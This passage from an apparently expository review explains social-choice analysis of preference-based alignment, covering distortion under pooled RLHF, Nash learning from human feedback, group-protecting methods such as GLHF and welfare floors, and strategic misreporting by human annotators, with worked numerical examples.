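Picking a single winner can also hide that people would accept several answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to evaluate three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, more than one answer each had the approval of at least two of the three people.

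That figure is weaker evidence of coexisting viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of the prompts would still have had more than one answer that a majority accepted. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because Chua and colleagues found coherent local and practical views behind some of the discarded answers.

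### Weak preferences and strong ones

Suppose 60% of people gain 0.1 if the chatbot gives answer A instead of answer B, and 40% lose 1. On average people lose 0.34, so a utilitarian would choose B. But if everyone reliably picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward.

Less reliable choices can give a better result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person a separate Bradley–Terry model. A person with utilities u(x) and u(y), both between 0 and 1, prefers x with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β says how reliably people choose what they like better. In the example, it has this effect:

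| β | The 60% choose A | The 40% choose A | A's overall win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | under 0.01% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | under 0.01% | 53% |
| 50 | 99% | under 0.01% | 60% |

B wins as long as β is below about 16. At β = 1, people who barely care choose almost at random, while those with a lot to lose choose their preferred option well over half the time. As a result, a preference ten times as strong counts about nine times as much. At β = 50, both groups almost always choose the option they prefer, so strong and weak preferences count the same.

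This depends on everyone having the same β. If β varied, an annotator who chose carefully would look, in the pooled data, like someone with a great deal at stake. The model therefore makes different people's utilities comparable by assuming that equally noisy choices mean equally strong preferences.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 might deliver only half the average utility that was possible. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the benchmark for RLHF, but egalitarians dispute that argument for adding up utilities.

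If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

once there are many possible answers. A case with β = 5 shows why. Suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. The other 80% get 0.1 from every answer except a, which gives them nothing. The first group almost always chooses a, and the second chooses it 38% of the time, so a wins about half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. The whole dataset looks like coin tosses, and a developer could find a only by luck. Yet a has an average utility of 0.2 and every other answer has 0.08, so a random choice among many answers loses a factor of about 2.5.

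| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven limit for RLHF without a drift penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proven limit for RLHF is the square of the best possible factor. RLHF picks the answer that does best against a typical rival, so the proof needs two comparisons, first between the winner and typical answers and then between typical answers and the best one, and each multiplies the limit by that factor. The true worst case may be below this limit, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always above the best possible factor when there are three or more answers, and at least about β when β is large.

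The same result applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, so the top-ranked language model may not be the most useful on average.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. Instead of using a reward model, it learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another. It treats training as a game in which two policies each submit an answer, and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare.) In practice, a language model trains against versions of itself.

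The winning policy may have to randomise, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose 55% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z and 65% prefer Z to X, so that each answer loses to another. A policy that gives X a third of the time, Y half the time and Z a sixth of the time ties with each of them on average. Social choice theorists call this a maximal lottery.

The proof of the distortion bound starts from the fact that, at β = 5, the chance that someone prefers an answer worth u to one worth v exceeds one half by at most 1.25u − 0.493v. Here 1.25 is the slope of the choice curve at its steepest point, where the two utilities are equal, and 0.493 is its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so 1.25 times the Nash policy's average utility must be at least 0.493 times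 the highest average. The highest average is therefore at most 2.53 times the Nash policy's. For other values of β, the ratio of the two slopes gives the formula above.

Nash learning can give a worse result than RLHF even though its worst case is better. In the earlier example with rankings of X, Y and Z, Nash learning always gives X, because X beats each rival by 51% to 49%. Suppose people choose very reliably, the 51% get 0.6 from X and 0.5 from Y, and the 49% get nothing from X and 1 from Y. The average utility is about 0.31 for X and 0.75 for Y. RLHF chooses Y if the three answers come up equally often and nothing limits drift.

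### Whether the worst case for RLHF is realistic

RLHF has a much higher worst-case distortion when it has to stay close to the base model. Gölz and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with β. Their construction works like this at β = 5, with three answers:

| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
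| Share of the answers people compare | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

Almost every comparison that involves a or b is against c. Answer b wins 3.6% of these and a wins 3.2%, so b gets a slightly higher reward, even though 71% of people would prefer a in a direct comparison. This does no harm if the trained model can give c. But if the base model splits its answers between a and b and almost never writes c, a limit on drift from the base model can rule out c while still allowing a or b. RLHF then moves the model to b, and average utility is about a sixth of what a would have given. In a similar case at β = 10, where only one person in 5,000 prefers b, average utility is about 1/500 of what a would have given.

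Nash learning avoids this problem. The policy it learns must at least tie with every opponent, including the best policy within the drift limit, so the proof above still holds.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, defend RLHF as a way to maximise average utility. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the base model produces. In the example, people mostly judge c, which the base model rarely produces. If the comparisons came from the base model, most would be between a and b, a would get the higher reward, and RLHF would choose it.

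Both papers give each person a separate Bradley–Terry model and compare the result with the best average utility. They differ in what they assume about training:

| | Gölz and colleagues | Oko and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that people compare | May differ from the base model's answers without limit | Differ by a bounded amount, B |
| Rewards | Used as fitted | Clipped, so that extreme values are cut off |
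| Distortion of RLHF with a drift limit | At least exponential in β in the worst case | Roughly proportional to β × B in a representative case, and to β when there is no mismatch |

Oko and colleagues measure B on a logarithmic scale. An answer that is 100 times as common in the comparisons as in the base model's output gives a B of about 4.6, and one that is 10,000 times as common gives about 9.2. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* accordingly calls the loss moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

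The two results are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues had left open the case without a mismatch. Which result applies to a given chatbot depends on how its developer collects comparisons. Sampling answers from the model about to be trained keeps the mismatch small, while reusing old comparisons of other models' answers could make it large. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently. The defence leaves out constants, so a distortion "of order β" at β = 5 could be 5 or 50. Nash learning still has the better proven guarantee.

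Even after choosing the right answers to compare, a developer still has to decide how much weight to give each source of feedback. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how average utility would change if the developer gave slightly more weight to one source. Under RLHF, these effects cancel out across the sources, but giving an individual source more or less weight could still raise average utility. With the best weights, no such change would raise it.

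### Recovering what pooling loses

The lower limit on distortion assumes honest answers and one comparison per person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the same factor can hold for every group at once if the system knows which groups a user belongs to. Halpern and colleagues describe other kinds of information that could help, such as how long a person takes to choose or which of three answers they like best.

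Asking each person for a second comparison can be enough under suitable conditions. In the coin-toss example, 20% of people love answer a and 80% mildly prefer everything else. Suppose each person compares a with two different rivals and chooses independently each time. About 31% will choose a both times, because the people who love it almost always do. Any other answer wins both of its comparisons only 25% of the time, so the results distinguish a from the rest.

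RLHF and Nash learning don't use this extra information, because they depend only on how often one answer beats another. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower limit still applies to both methods however many comparisons each person makes. A developer who wants to use the extra information has to record which comparisons came from the same person.

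## Alignment methods that protect groups

If developers record who made each comparison, they can estimate each group's preferences before combining them. Some methods then try to make the result for the worst-off group as good as possible. Others compare each group's result with the best it could have had, or set a minimum below which nobody may fall.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two equally large parties and three possible answers:

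| Answer | Reward for party 1 | Reward for party 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

In the pooled data, every pair of answers splits 50:50. A single reward model therefore can't distinguish B, the compromise, from A and C, and the chatbot may give A or C by chance. If the developer fits one reward function per party, Nash and egalitarian welfare both rank B first, because A and C each leave one party with nothing. Separating the parties doesn't help under utilitarian welfare, since all three answers have an average reward of 0.5. It also matters less if the chatbot can randomise. If it gives A half the time and C half the time, each party has an expected reward of 0.5, the same as under B, so B is better only if the welfare function applies to each answer separately.

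Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues published MaxMin-RLHF, an early method for unlabelled groups, in 2024. Zhong and colleagues describe it as learning a mixture of reward models for these hidden groups, then applying an egalitarian objective that aims to make the language model do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

A program can find hidden groups if each person makes more than one comparison. Suppose everyone in the example compares A with B and then B with C, and picks their preferred answer about 92% of the time (β = 5). About 43% of people will choose A and then B, another 43% will choose B and then C, and the other 14% will give one of the two remaining combinations. Somebody who chose A and then B has a more than 99% chance of belonging to party 1.

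Even after finding the groups, the developer has to set a zero point for each group's rewards to tell which group is worst off, because it can't be inferred from comparisons. One option is to count each group's least favourite answer as zero. The result also depends on how many hidden groups the program looks for. With two, it may merge a small minority into a larger group, and with 20, it may let a handful of people with unusual tastes determine the policy.

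### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows which party made each comparison. They circulated their first version in March 2024, when few researchers had studied feedback from people with different preferences. Their method produces one policy for everyone from a fixed set of past comparisons, in which some parties may have said very little. It has three steps:

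1. It estimates all the parties' reward functions together. Each reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the method assumes that the parties' weights combine a few common patterns. With 20 parties and 100 features, separate estimates would need 2,000 weights. With three common patterns, 300 numbers describe the patterns and 60 more describe how strongly each party follows them.
2. It works out a margin of error for each party's rewards.
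3. It picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards within those margins. The welfare function can be utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian.

The third step is cautious, unlike the optimistic algorithm that Mandal and Gan use while a policy runs. Their planner can try an uncertain option and learn from the result, but a developer with a fixed dataset can't, so caution makes more sense for the developer.

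The harm from uncertainty depends on the welfare function. Suppose answer B has an estimated reward of 0.5 for each party, give or take 0.1. A new answer, D, has an estimated reward of 0.8 for party 1, give or take 0.1, and 0.6 for party 2, give or take 0.4, because party 2 has made few comparisons. The lowest plausible rewards are (0.4, 0.4) for B and (0.7, 0.2) for D. On these values, D scores higher under utilitarian welfare, with an average of 0.45 against 0.4, but B scores higher under Nash welfare, with 0.4 against about 0.37, and under egalitarian welfare. D has the higher central estimate for both parties, so a party with little data can miss out on an answer it would have liked.

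Zhong and colleagues prove limits, for finite datasets, on how far the chosen policy's welfare can fall short of the best. The limits hold only if the reward functions have the assumed form, the parties differ enough to reveal the common patterns, and the old comparisons cover the relevant answers. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet when a new model writes answers unlike those in the old data. The analysis also assumes that people answer honestly.

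A second version of the method uses no reward functions, so that it can handle parties whose preferences may be circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It combines the parties' pairwise preferences and has the same goal as Nash learning, again allowing for errors in the estimates.

### Why equal training loss is not equal welfare

Group robust preference optimisation (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) protects groups during training instead. According to Brodkey and colleagues, it gives the language model a label for the user's group and minimises the largest training loss of any group. The loss measures how badly the model fits the group's comparisons, and training gives more weight to groups with larger losses. The method can use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

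A large loss may only mean that a group's members disagree. Suppose group 1's members split 50:50 on every comparison, so no model can have an average loss below about 0.69 for them. In group 2, 90% of members prefer the same answer, and a good model could reach a loss of about 0.33. If the model predicts only 60% support for that answer, group 2's loss is about 0.55. The largest loss is still group 1's 0.69, so the objective cannot be improved further, although group 2 has clear preferences that the model has barely learned. Brodkey and colleagues point out more generally that the method controls the largest loss but not how far each group is from its own best possible loss.

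A low loss also isn't the same as high welfare, because people's choices may say little about how much they gain or lose.

### A guarantee for every group at once

Brodkey and colleagues measure a group's distortion by comparing what its members get with the best result they could have had. For a given prompt, a lottery assigns a probability to each candidate answer. The group's best result comes from the lottery that would give its members the highest average utility without exceeding a limit on drift from a reference model.

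The developer could run Nash learning on each group separately if no one belonged to more than one group. But a woman over 45 belongs to at least two groups, which may want different answers, and she can receive only one lottery. The developer could instead learn a lottery for every combination of memberships, but most combinations would have very little data because six groups allow up to 64 combinations and 20 groups allow more than a million.

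The researchers' algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), avoids this by keeping one lottery and one weight for each group. For each training user, it does the following:

1. It averages the lotteries of all the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
2. It shows the user two answers. One comes from the averaged lottery and the other is a random choice from the remaining answers.
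3. In each of the user's groups, it moves the group's lottery towards the answer that won and away from the one that lost.
4. It raises a group's weight if that group's own lottery would have done better than the average in this comparison, and lowers the weight if it would have done worse.

Suppose the averaged lottery gives answer a 60% of the time and answer b 20% of the time, and the user prefers b. The algorithm scores b at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and a at −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. A group whose own lottery gives answer b 50% of the time and answer a 30% of the time scores 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.3, so its weight rises by 15% at the fastest learning rate. The averaged lottery always scores zero, so the weights of the user's groups can't all rise.

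The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds. To answer a new user, the system can pick a past round at random and use the lottery that round's policy gives to someone with the user's group memberships.

The guarantee concerns a contest between the policy and any fixed lottery within the drift limit. A group's members compare one answer from each, and the margin is the lottery's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no lottery has an average margin above

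8√x + 8x, where x = (m − 1)H / (Tp)

in any of the groups. Here m is the number of answers, T is the number of training users, each making one comparison, and p is the group's share of the population. H depends mainly on the drift limit, the confidence level and the logarithm of the number of groups.

As the amount of data grows, the margin approaches zero, and the limit on each group's distortion approaches the one Nash learning gives the whole population (about 2.53 at β = 5). No method can guarantee a lower limit in general, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want.

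The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members agree. Suppose a group's members would average a utility of 0.9 if each received their personal favourite, and 0.85 under the best single lottery. The general limit guarantees them about 0.34. A second theorem limits the loss to about 1.53 times the gap between 0.9 and 0.85, which guarantees them about 0.77. If the members all share a favourite and the drift limit permits it, their distortion approaches 1.

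A guarantee for each group doesn't necessarily hold for the whole population. In one of the paper's examples, the population has three equally large parts, and everyone gets 1 from answer A and nothing from B. Parts 1 and 2 form one group, and parts 2 and 3 form another. A policy that gives A only to part 2 gives each group an average of 0.5, which is a distortion of 2. The population's average is only a third, a distortion of 3, because part 2 counts in both groups. The developer can prevent this by adding a group that contains everyone.

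### The coffee test

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They set aside 375 of the 3,744 respondents to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the test. The six groups were respondents as a whole, people aged 45 or over, women, people with low coffee expertise, people with children, and people who worked from home.

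The researchers turned ratings from 1 to 5 into utilities from 0 to 1 and used them to simulate one comparison for each training respondent. The higher-rated coffee always won, and a coin toss settled ties. They then measured utility on respondents excluded from training. Because of the drift limit, no lottery could give one coffee more than about 73% of the time.

A second test used six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, rated them while playing 16 characters who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group fared worst in each run:

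| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With the six groups, the worst-served coffee drinkers got roughly 93% of their benchmark, compared with about 78% under Nash learning. The difference in distortion was 0.20 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.25).

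Choosing a coffee at random did better for the worst-served group than either method that learned one lottery for everyone. Those methods raised average utility by moving towards the most popular coffees, which people aged 45 or over, women and inexperienced drinkers tended to like less. Much of GLHF's gain over Nash learning therefore came from avoiding this harm, and GLHF improved on the random choice by only 0.04. The random choice did far worse with the answers about the sky, partly because two of the six were false.

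Some features of the tests favoured GLHF. The researchers deliberately included groups whose preferences differed from the majority's, and they had already explored the coffee data. They also didn't compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership, so the results support using membership more than this particular algorithm. With less reliable comparisons (β = 4), GLHF still led on the coffees, with 1.09 against 1.27 for Nash learning.

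The theorem also doesn't explain the good results. Its bound on distortion is infinite when choices are perfectly reliable. Its bound on the winning margin is also weak with about 3,000 training respondents. At 95% confidence, that bound is about 0.85 for the whole population and exceeds 1 for people aged 45 or over, so it rules nothing out for the older group. Lowering it to 0.1 for that group would take about 1.35 million comparisons.

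GLHF protects groups by giving them different answers. That is why its distortion for all coffee drinkers together was 0.992, slightly better than any single lottery within the drift limit. A café can give different groups different coffee, but an office with one coffee pot can't, and a chatbot that has to recommend one plan to a whole town has the same limitation.

### Impact vectors

A single model for everyone can be designed to give each person a minimum utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes how to calculate one model's effects on many people at once. The method treats every question as a choice between two answers and describes each answer by a list of features. Person n's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ_n.

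For question z, let α_z be the first answer's features minus the second's. If the model gives the first answer with probability p_z, its impact vector is

ψ = average over questions of α_z × (p_z − 1/2)

The vector ψ records how much more of each feature the model delivers, on average, than a coin toss between the two answers would. Person n gains α_z · θ_n when the model gives the first answer instead of the second. Her average gain over a coin toss is therefore θ_n · ψ, which is each entry in ψ multiplied by her weight for that feature, then summed. The model's parameters affect its choices in a complicated way, but given ψ, each person's welfare is a weighted sum of its entries.

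Suppose two questions are equally common. The first has one answer with four more units of detail than the other, and the second has one answer that is four units warmer than the other. If the model always gives the more detailed answer to the first question and the warmer answer to the second, ψ is (1, 1). Two people value a unit of detail at 2 and a unit of warmth at 1, so each gains 3. A third person values detail at −3 and warmth at 1, so she loses 2.

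The possible impact vectors form a polytope, as occupancy measures do. In the example, the polytope is a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. Maximising average welfare is therefore a linear problem, and setting a minimum for any person adds one linear constraint. Each vector inside the polytope corresponds to a set of model parameters, so a developer can choose the impact first and then find parameters that produce it. Vectors on the boundary require the model to give some answers with certainty, a certainty it can only approach.

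### Pooled feedback as a randomly drawn labeller

The paper uses impact vectors to explain what pooled RLHF does. If the training questions match those that users ask, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a policy that picks a labeller at random for each question and gives the answer that labeller would choose. The model may still differ from that policy on individual questions. The average effects match because, when the reward model best fits the data, the features of the answers it is expected to choose match, on average, the features of the answers that labellers chose.

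In the example, if people always choose the answer they prefer, the model gives the detailed answer two-thirds of the time and always gives the warmer one. The two people who like detail each gain 1.67, and the person who dislikes it neither gains nor loses. If the group had one more person who liked detail, the model would give the detailed answer 75% of the time, and the person who dislikes it would lose 0.5.

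This account may understate how much pooled RLHF disadvantages minorities in practice. It assumes that the trained model chooses answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts. With a weak drift penalty, as in an earlier example, the model can instead almost always choose the answer that a 60% majority prefers.

### What a welfare floor costs

A welfare floor is the lowest welfare that the developer will allow a person to have. The developer maximises average welfare subject to every person's floor. These are the results for the three people in the example:

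| Floor | Chance of the detailed answer | Each of the two who like detail | The one who dislikes it | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 3 | −2 | 1.33 |
| −1 | 83% | 2.33 | −1 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 67% | 1.67 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Algorithmic Impact* proves that enforcing a floor is equivalent to giving more weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, the third person's weight rises from 1/3 to 4/9, while the others keep 1/3 each. But at these weights the gains and losses from detail cancel out, so the weighted total is the same however often the model gives the detailed answer. The developer therefore needs the floor as well as the new weights to find the right probability of giving that answer.

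Raising the floor never increases average welfare, and each further increase reduces it by at least as much as an earlier increase of the same size. In the example, equal increases reduce it by equal amounts. A floor of zero is always achievable, because a model that tosses a coin on every question gives everyone a welfare of exactly zero. A higher floor may be impossible if people disagree strongly.

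How much the floor protects people depends on the two answers in the coin toss. A person with a welfare of zero is still doing well if both answers are good, but a guarantee of doing no worse than a coin toss gives little protection if one of them is dangerous. An advantage of a floor of zero is that it can be checked without comparing different people's utilities, since doubling a person's weights can't turn a gain into a loss. The same is true of a floor that limits each person's loss to, say, 5% of the most she could have gained. However, the average that the developer maximises still depends on how each person's utilities are scaled.

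A developer can also limit each person's loss according to how much society gains. Under what the paper calls public spirit, a parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets how large a loss each person should accept for a given rise in average welfare. At γ = 0 nobody may lose, and at γ = 0.5 nobody may lose more than the rise in average welfare. In the example, γ = 0.5 allows the detailed answer 87.5% of the time, which makes the average gain and the third person's loss both 1.25.

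### The four datasets

The researchers tested these methods on people's choices about kidney patients, donated food, accidents involving self-driving cars and chatbot answers. The food data came from *WeBuildAI*, and the accident data came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a car should save. The chatbot data came from Community Alignment, which has more than 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The researchers used only the comparisons from the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20, and they described the answers by 15 features.

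Among these annotators, both the model that maximised average welfare and pooled RLHF left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Adding a welfare floor kept anyone from falling below the chosen level. Average welfare fell as the floor rose towards zero, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. If one of these people left the dataset, everyone else would gain, so a developer who looked only at the average would have a reason to exclude the people the floor is supposed to protect.

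The floors apply to preferences that a program has estimated, so how well they protect people depends on how accurate the estimates are. The researchers checked how well each person's estimated preferences predicted their other choices. They also split each person's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much every participant's presence helped or harmed every other participant. The last column shows the correlation between the two sets of estimates, with 1 being perfect.

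| Data | Choices predicted correctly | Log loss (a coin toss scores 0.69) | Agreement between halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney patients | 87.8% | 0.285 | 0.90 |
| Donated food | 79.5% | 0.447 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot answers | 74.5% | 0.512 | 0.39 |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 1.005 | 0.08 |

The kidney estimates look reliable, and each participant made hundreds of comparisons. The Moral Machine estimates predict more than half of the choices correctly, but their log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, is worse than that of a coin toss. A floor based on them could easily protect the wrong people. The chatbot estimates fall in between. A developer could probably trust them for the overall pattern, but should hesitate to use them to name the few annotators who leave the rest worse off.

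More complicated utilities didn't help much. Adding squared features improved log loss only for the kidney data. In all four datasets, treating the more complicated utilities as if they were simple weighted sums reduced average welfare by at most 4%.

### Who defines the groups

Each method needs different information about people, and needs it at different times:

| Method | Who defines the groups | Needed in training | Needed when answering |
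| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The program infers them | Comparisons | Nothing |
| Multi-party RLHF (Zhong and colleagues) | The developer or another authority | Each comparison's party | Nothing |
| Group robust optimisation | The developer | Each comparison's group | The user's group |
| GLHF | The developer | Each person's groups | The user's groups |
| Welfare floors | Nobody, if each person has her own floor | Which comparisons each person made | Nothing |

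Zhong and colleagues say that somebody else has to specify the parties, their weights and which of their preferences are acceptable. This matters because a group that nobody lists has no guarantee of its own. In the earlier example with the town and the villages, a guarantee for group 2 as a whole would still have allowed the villagers to do badly.

By the formula above, a developer using GLHF who wanted the same guarantee for 1,000 groups instead of six would need only about twice as many comparisons, if the smallest group stayed the same size. But a group with 1% of the population needs about 14 times as many comparisons as one with 14%. A developer could therefore include most of the groups that people ask for, but would have to collect extra data from the smallest ones.

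Many users won't say which groups they belong to. In the coffee test, respondents who hadn't reported a characteristic, such as age or gender, were counted among all respondents but not in the groups based on that characteristic. A chatbot could guess users' groups from past conversations, but then the guarantee would cover, for example, the people it classifies as older rather than the people who are older. Someone it misclassifies might get answers meant for others. People may also have good reasons not to reveal an illness or a religion, even if revealing it would get them better answers.

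With a single policy for everyone, only the annotators have to say which group they belong to, not the users. Inferring groups from comparisons avoids asking anyone, but it groups people by shared taste, such as a liking for long answers. A poor or persecuted minority whose members have varied tastes may not appear as a group at all. Brodkey and colleagues also mention a 2025 method by Halpern, Micha and others that needs neither identities nor groups. It learns several reward functions so that, for each pair of answers, the share of functions that score one answer higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it. This records disagreement but does not guarantee any particular group a level of welfare.

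Individual floors don't require anyone to define groups, but they cover only people with enough recorded comparisons. A chatbot's 2,387 annotators could each have a floor while millions of its users had none. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a policy chosen for a large random sample of a population also does nearly as well as possible for the average person in that population. The result doesn't extend to floors, so a user whose preferences no annotator shares could still do worse than under a coin toss.

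The paper acknowledges that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but adds that developers already set weights when they recruit annotators. If pooled RLHF acts like a randomly drawn labeller, a company that collects 90% of its comparisons from one country gives that country 90% of the influence.

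## Stakeholders who misreport their preferences

The methods described so far mostly assume that people report their preferences truthfully. But someone who knows how a planner will combine the reports may get a better outcome by misreporting her preferences. In the running example, a utilitarian planner picks A = (9, 1) over B = (5, 4) and C = (4.2, 4.2). If group 2 doubles its reported returns, the planner picks B, just as it did after the accidental change of units earlier. Group 2's true return rises from 1 to 4, and group 1's falls from 9 to 5.

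Group 2 can do slightly better by multiplying its reported returns by five, which gets it C, its favourite. Group 1 can respond by inflating its own reported returns. Only the ratio between the two exaggerations affects the planner's choice, so the choice depends on who exaggerates more.

Under other welfare functions, groups benefit from different lies. Multiplying a group's returns by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximizes Nash welfare, but group 2 can still get C by claiming returns of 0, 1 and 2 from A, B and C. An egalitarian planner picks C if everyone is honest, but group 1 can get A instead by claiming low returns of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

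Asking only for rankings doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In the earlier example with three chatbot answers, 41% of people ranked them X, Y, Z, 10% ranked them X, Z, Y, and 49% ranked them Y, Z, X. Y had the highest Borda score, so it got the highest reward. If the 41% falsely put Y last, X wins 51% of its comparisons, Z wins 50% and Y wins 49%, so X comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators can have this kind of incentive when pooled feedback works like a Borda count.

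A method is strategyproof if no stakeholder can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This is easy to achieve on its own, because a planner who always picks the same outcome gives nobody a reason to lie. Researchers therefore often require unanimity as well, which means that if everyone has the same preferences, the method must choose the outcome they all like best.

### Menus, votes and random dictators

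*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, the source of the impact vectors in the previous section, shows that every strategyproof method works like a menu. The other participants' reports determine which outcomes are on a person's menu, and the method gives her the one she reports liking most. She can't add anything to the menu by lying, so she has no reason to lie. The utilitarian planner isn't strategyproof. Group 2 can get A, B or C by scaling its report, but an honest report gets it A, the worst of the three for it.

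Nobody has an explicit description of all strategyproof methods, even for lotteries over a finite number of options. The paper therefore studies particular types, starting with voting by query. Participants vote on each question separately, and a vote records only which answer someone prefers, not how strongly. The voting rule can be a simple majority or any other rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely and a unanimous choice always wins.

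In the previous section's example, two people liked detailed answers, one disliked them, and all three liked warm answers. Under majority voting, the first person, who likes detail, breaks a tie between the other two. Her menu therefore includes both the detailed and the plain answer, and she gets the one she prefers. The person who dislikes detail is outvoted by the other two, so her menu has only one outcome and she can't gain by misreporting her preferences.

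Voting by query is strategyproof because each person's welfare is a sum over questions, and on each question an honest vote can only help her. The argument wouldn't apply to someone who cares how the answers relate to each other, for example whether the chatbot's advice is consistent.

It also covers only people who act alone. Suppose one person gains 5 from a yes on question 1 and loses 1 from a yes on question 2, a second person has the reverse preferences, and a third wants no on both. If everyone votes honestly, the majority votes no on both questions. If the first two people agree to vote yes on both, each of them gains 4.

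A random dictatorship is another form of voting by query. It picks a person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and gives the answer she prefers. A developer could train a separate model for each person, but *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a single model can have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or in the limit. In the example, all three people want warm answers. A single model is never completely certain to give a warm answer, so it can only approach the random dictatorship. If the three people also disagreed about warmth, the match could be exact.

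Pooled RLHF acts on average like a randomly drawn labeller, as explained in the previous section, so it is strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer. If their choices are noisy, they can gain by exaggerating. For example, someone with a mild preference might naturally choose an answer 73% of the time, but she gains by choosing it every time, which few people would call lying.

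This result differs from the Borda example, where lying about Y and Z helped the liars, because that example assumes the trained model gives only the answer with the highest reward. Under that assumption, lowering Y's reward helps X. If the model instead follows a random labeller on each pair, the lie doesn't help X against Y. It only makes the model more likely to choose Z over Y, which the liars don't want.

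### What honesty costs

Counting votes without their strength can greatly reduce total welfare. Suppose nine people each gain 1 if the chatbot gives answer A instead of B, and a tenth loses 20. Compared with a coin toss, always giving B produces a total gain of 5.5. A random dictatorship gives A 90% of the time, for a total loss of 4.4. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, whatever probabilities it uses. The worst cases arise when a few people care a lot and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

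The losses were smaller in the four datasets from the previous section. The table shows how much of the best average welfare a random dictatorship with equal probabilities lost, and the majority's lead on a typical question.

| Data | Welfare lost | Average lead of the majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
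| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points |

The paper calls these losses limited, but a quarter of the possible gain is a lot for a chatbot's users to lose. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable because the estimated preferences predicted people's choices poorly. Losses were smaller where people agreed more.

The paper reports these losses only for the random dictatorship, and majority voting on each question might do better. In the example with detail and warmth, majority voting gives the highest possible average welfare, but the person who dislikes detail is worse off than under the random dictatorship.

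### The median of separately fitted models

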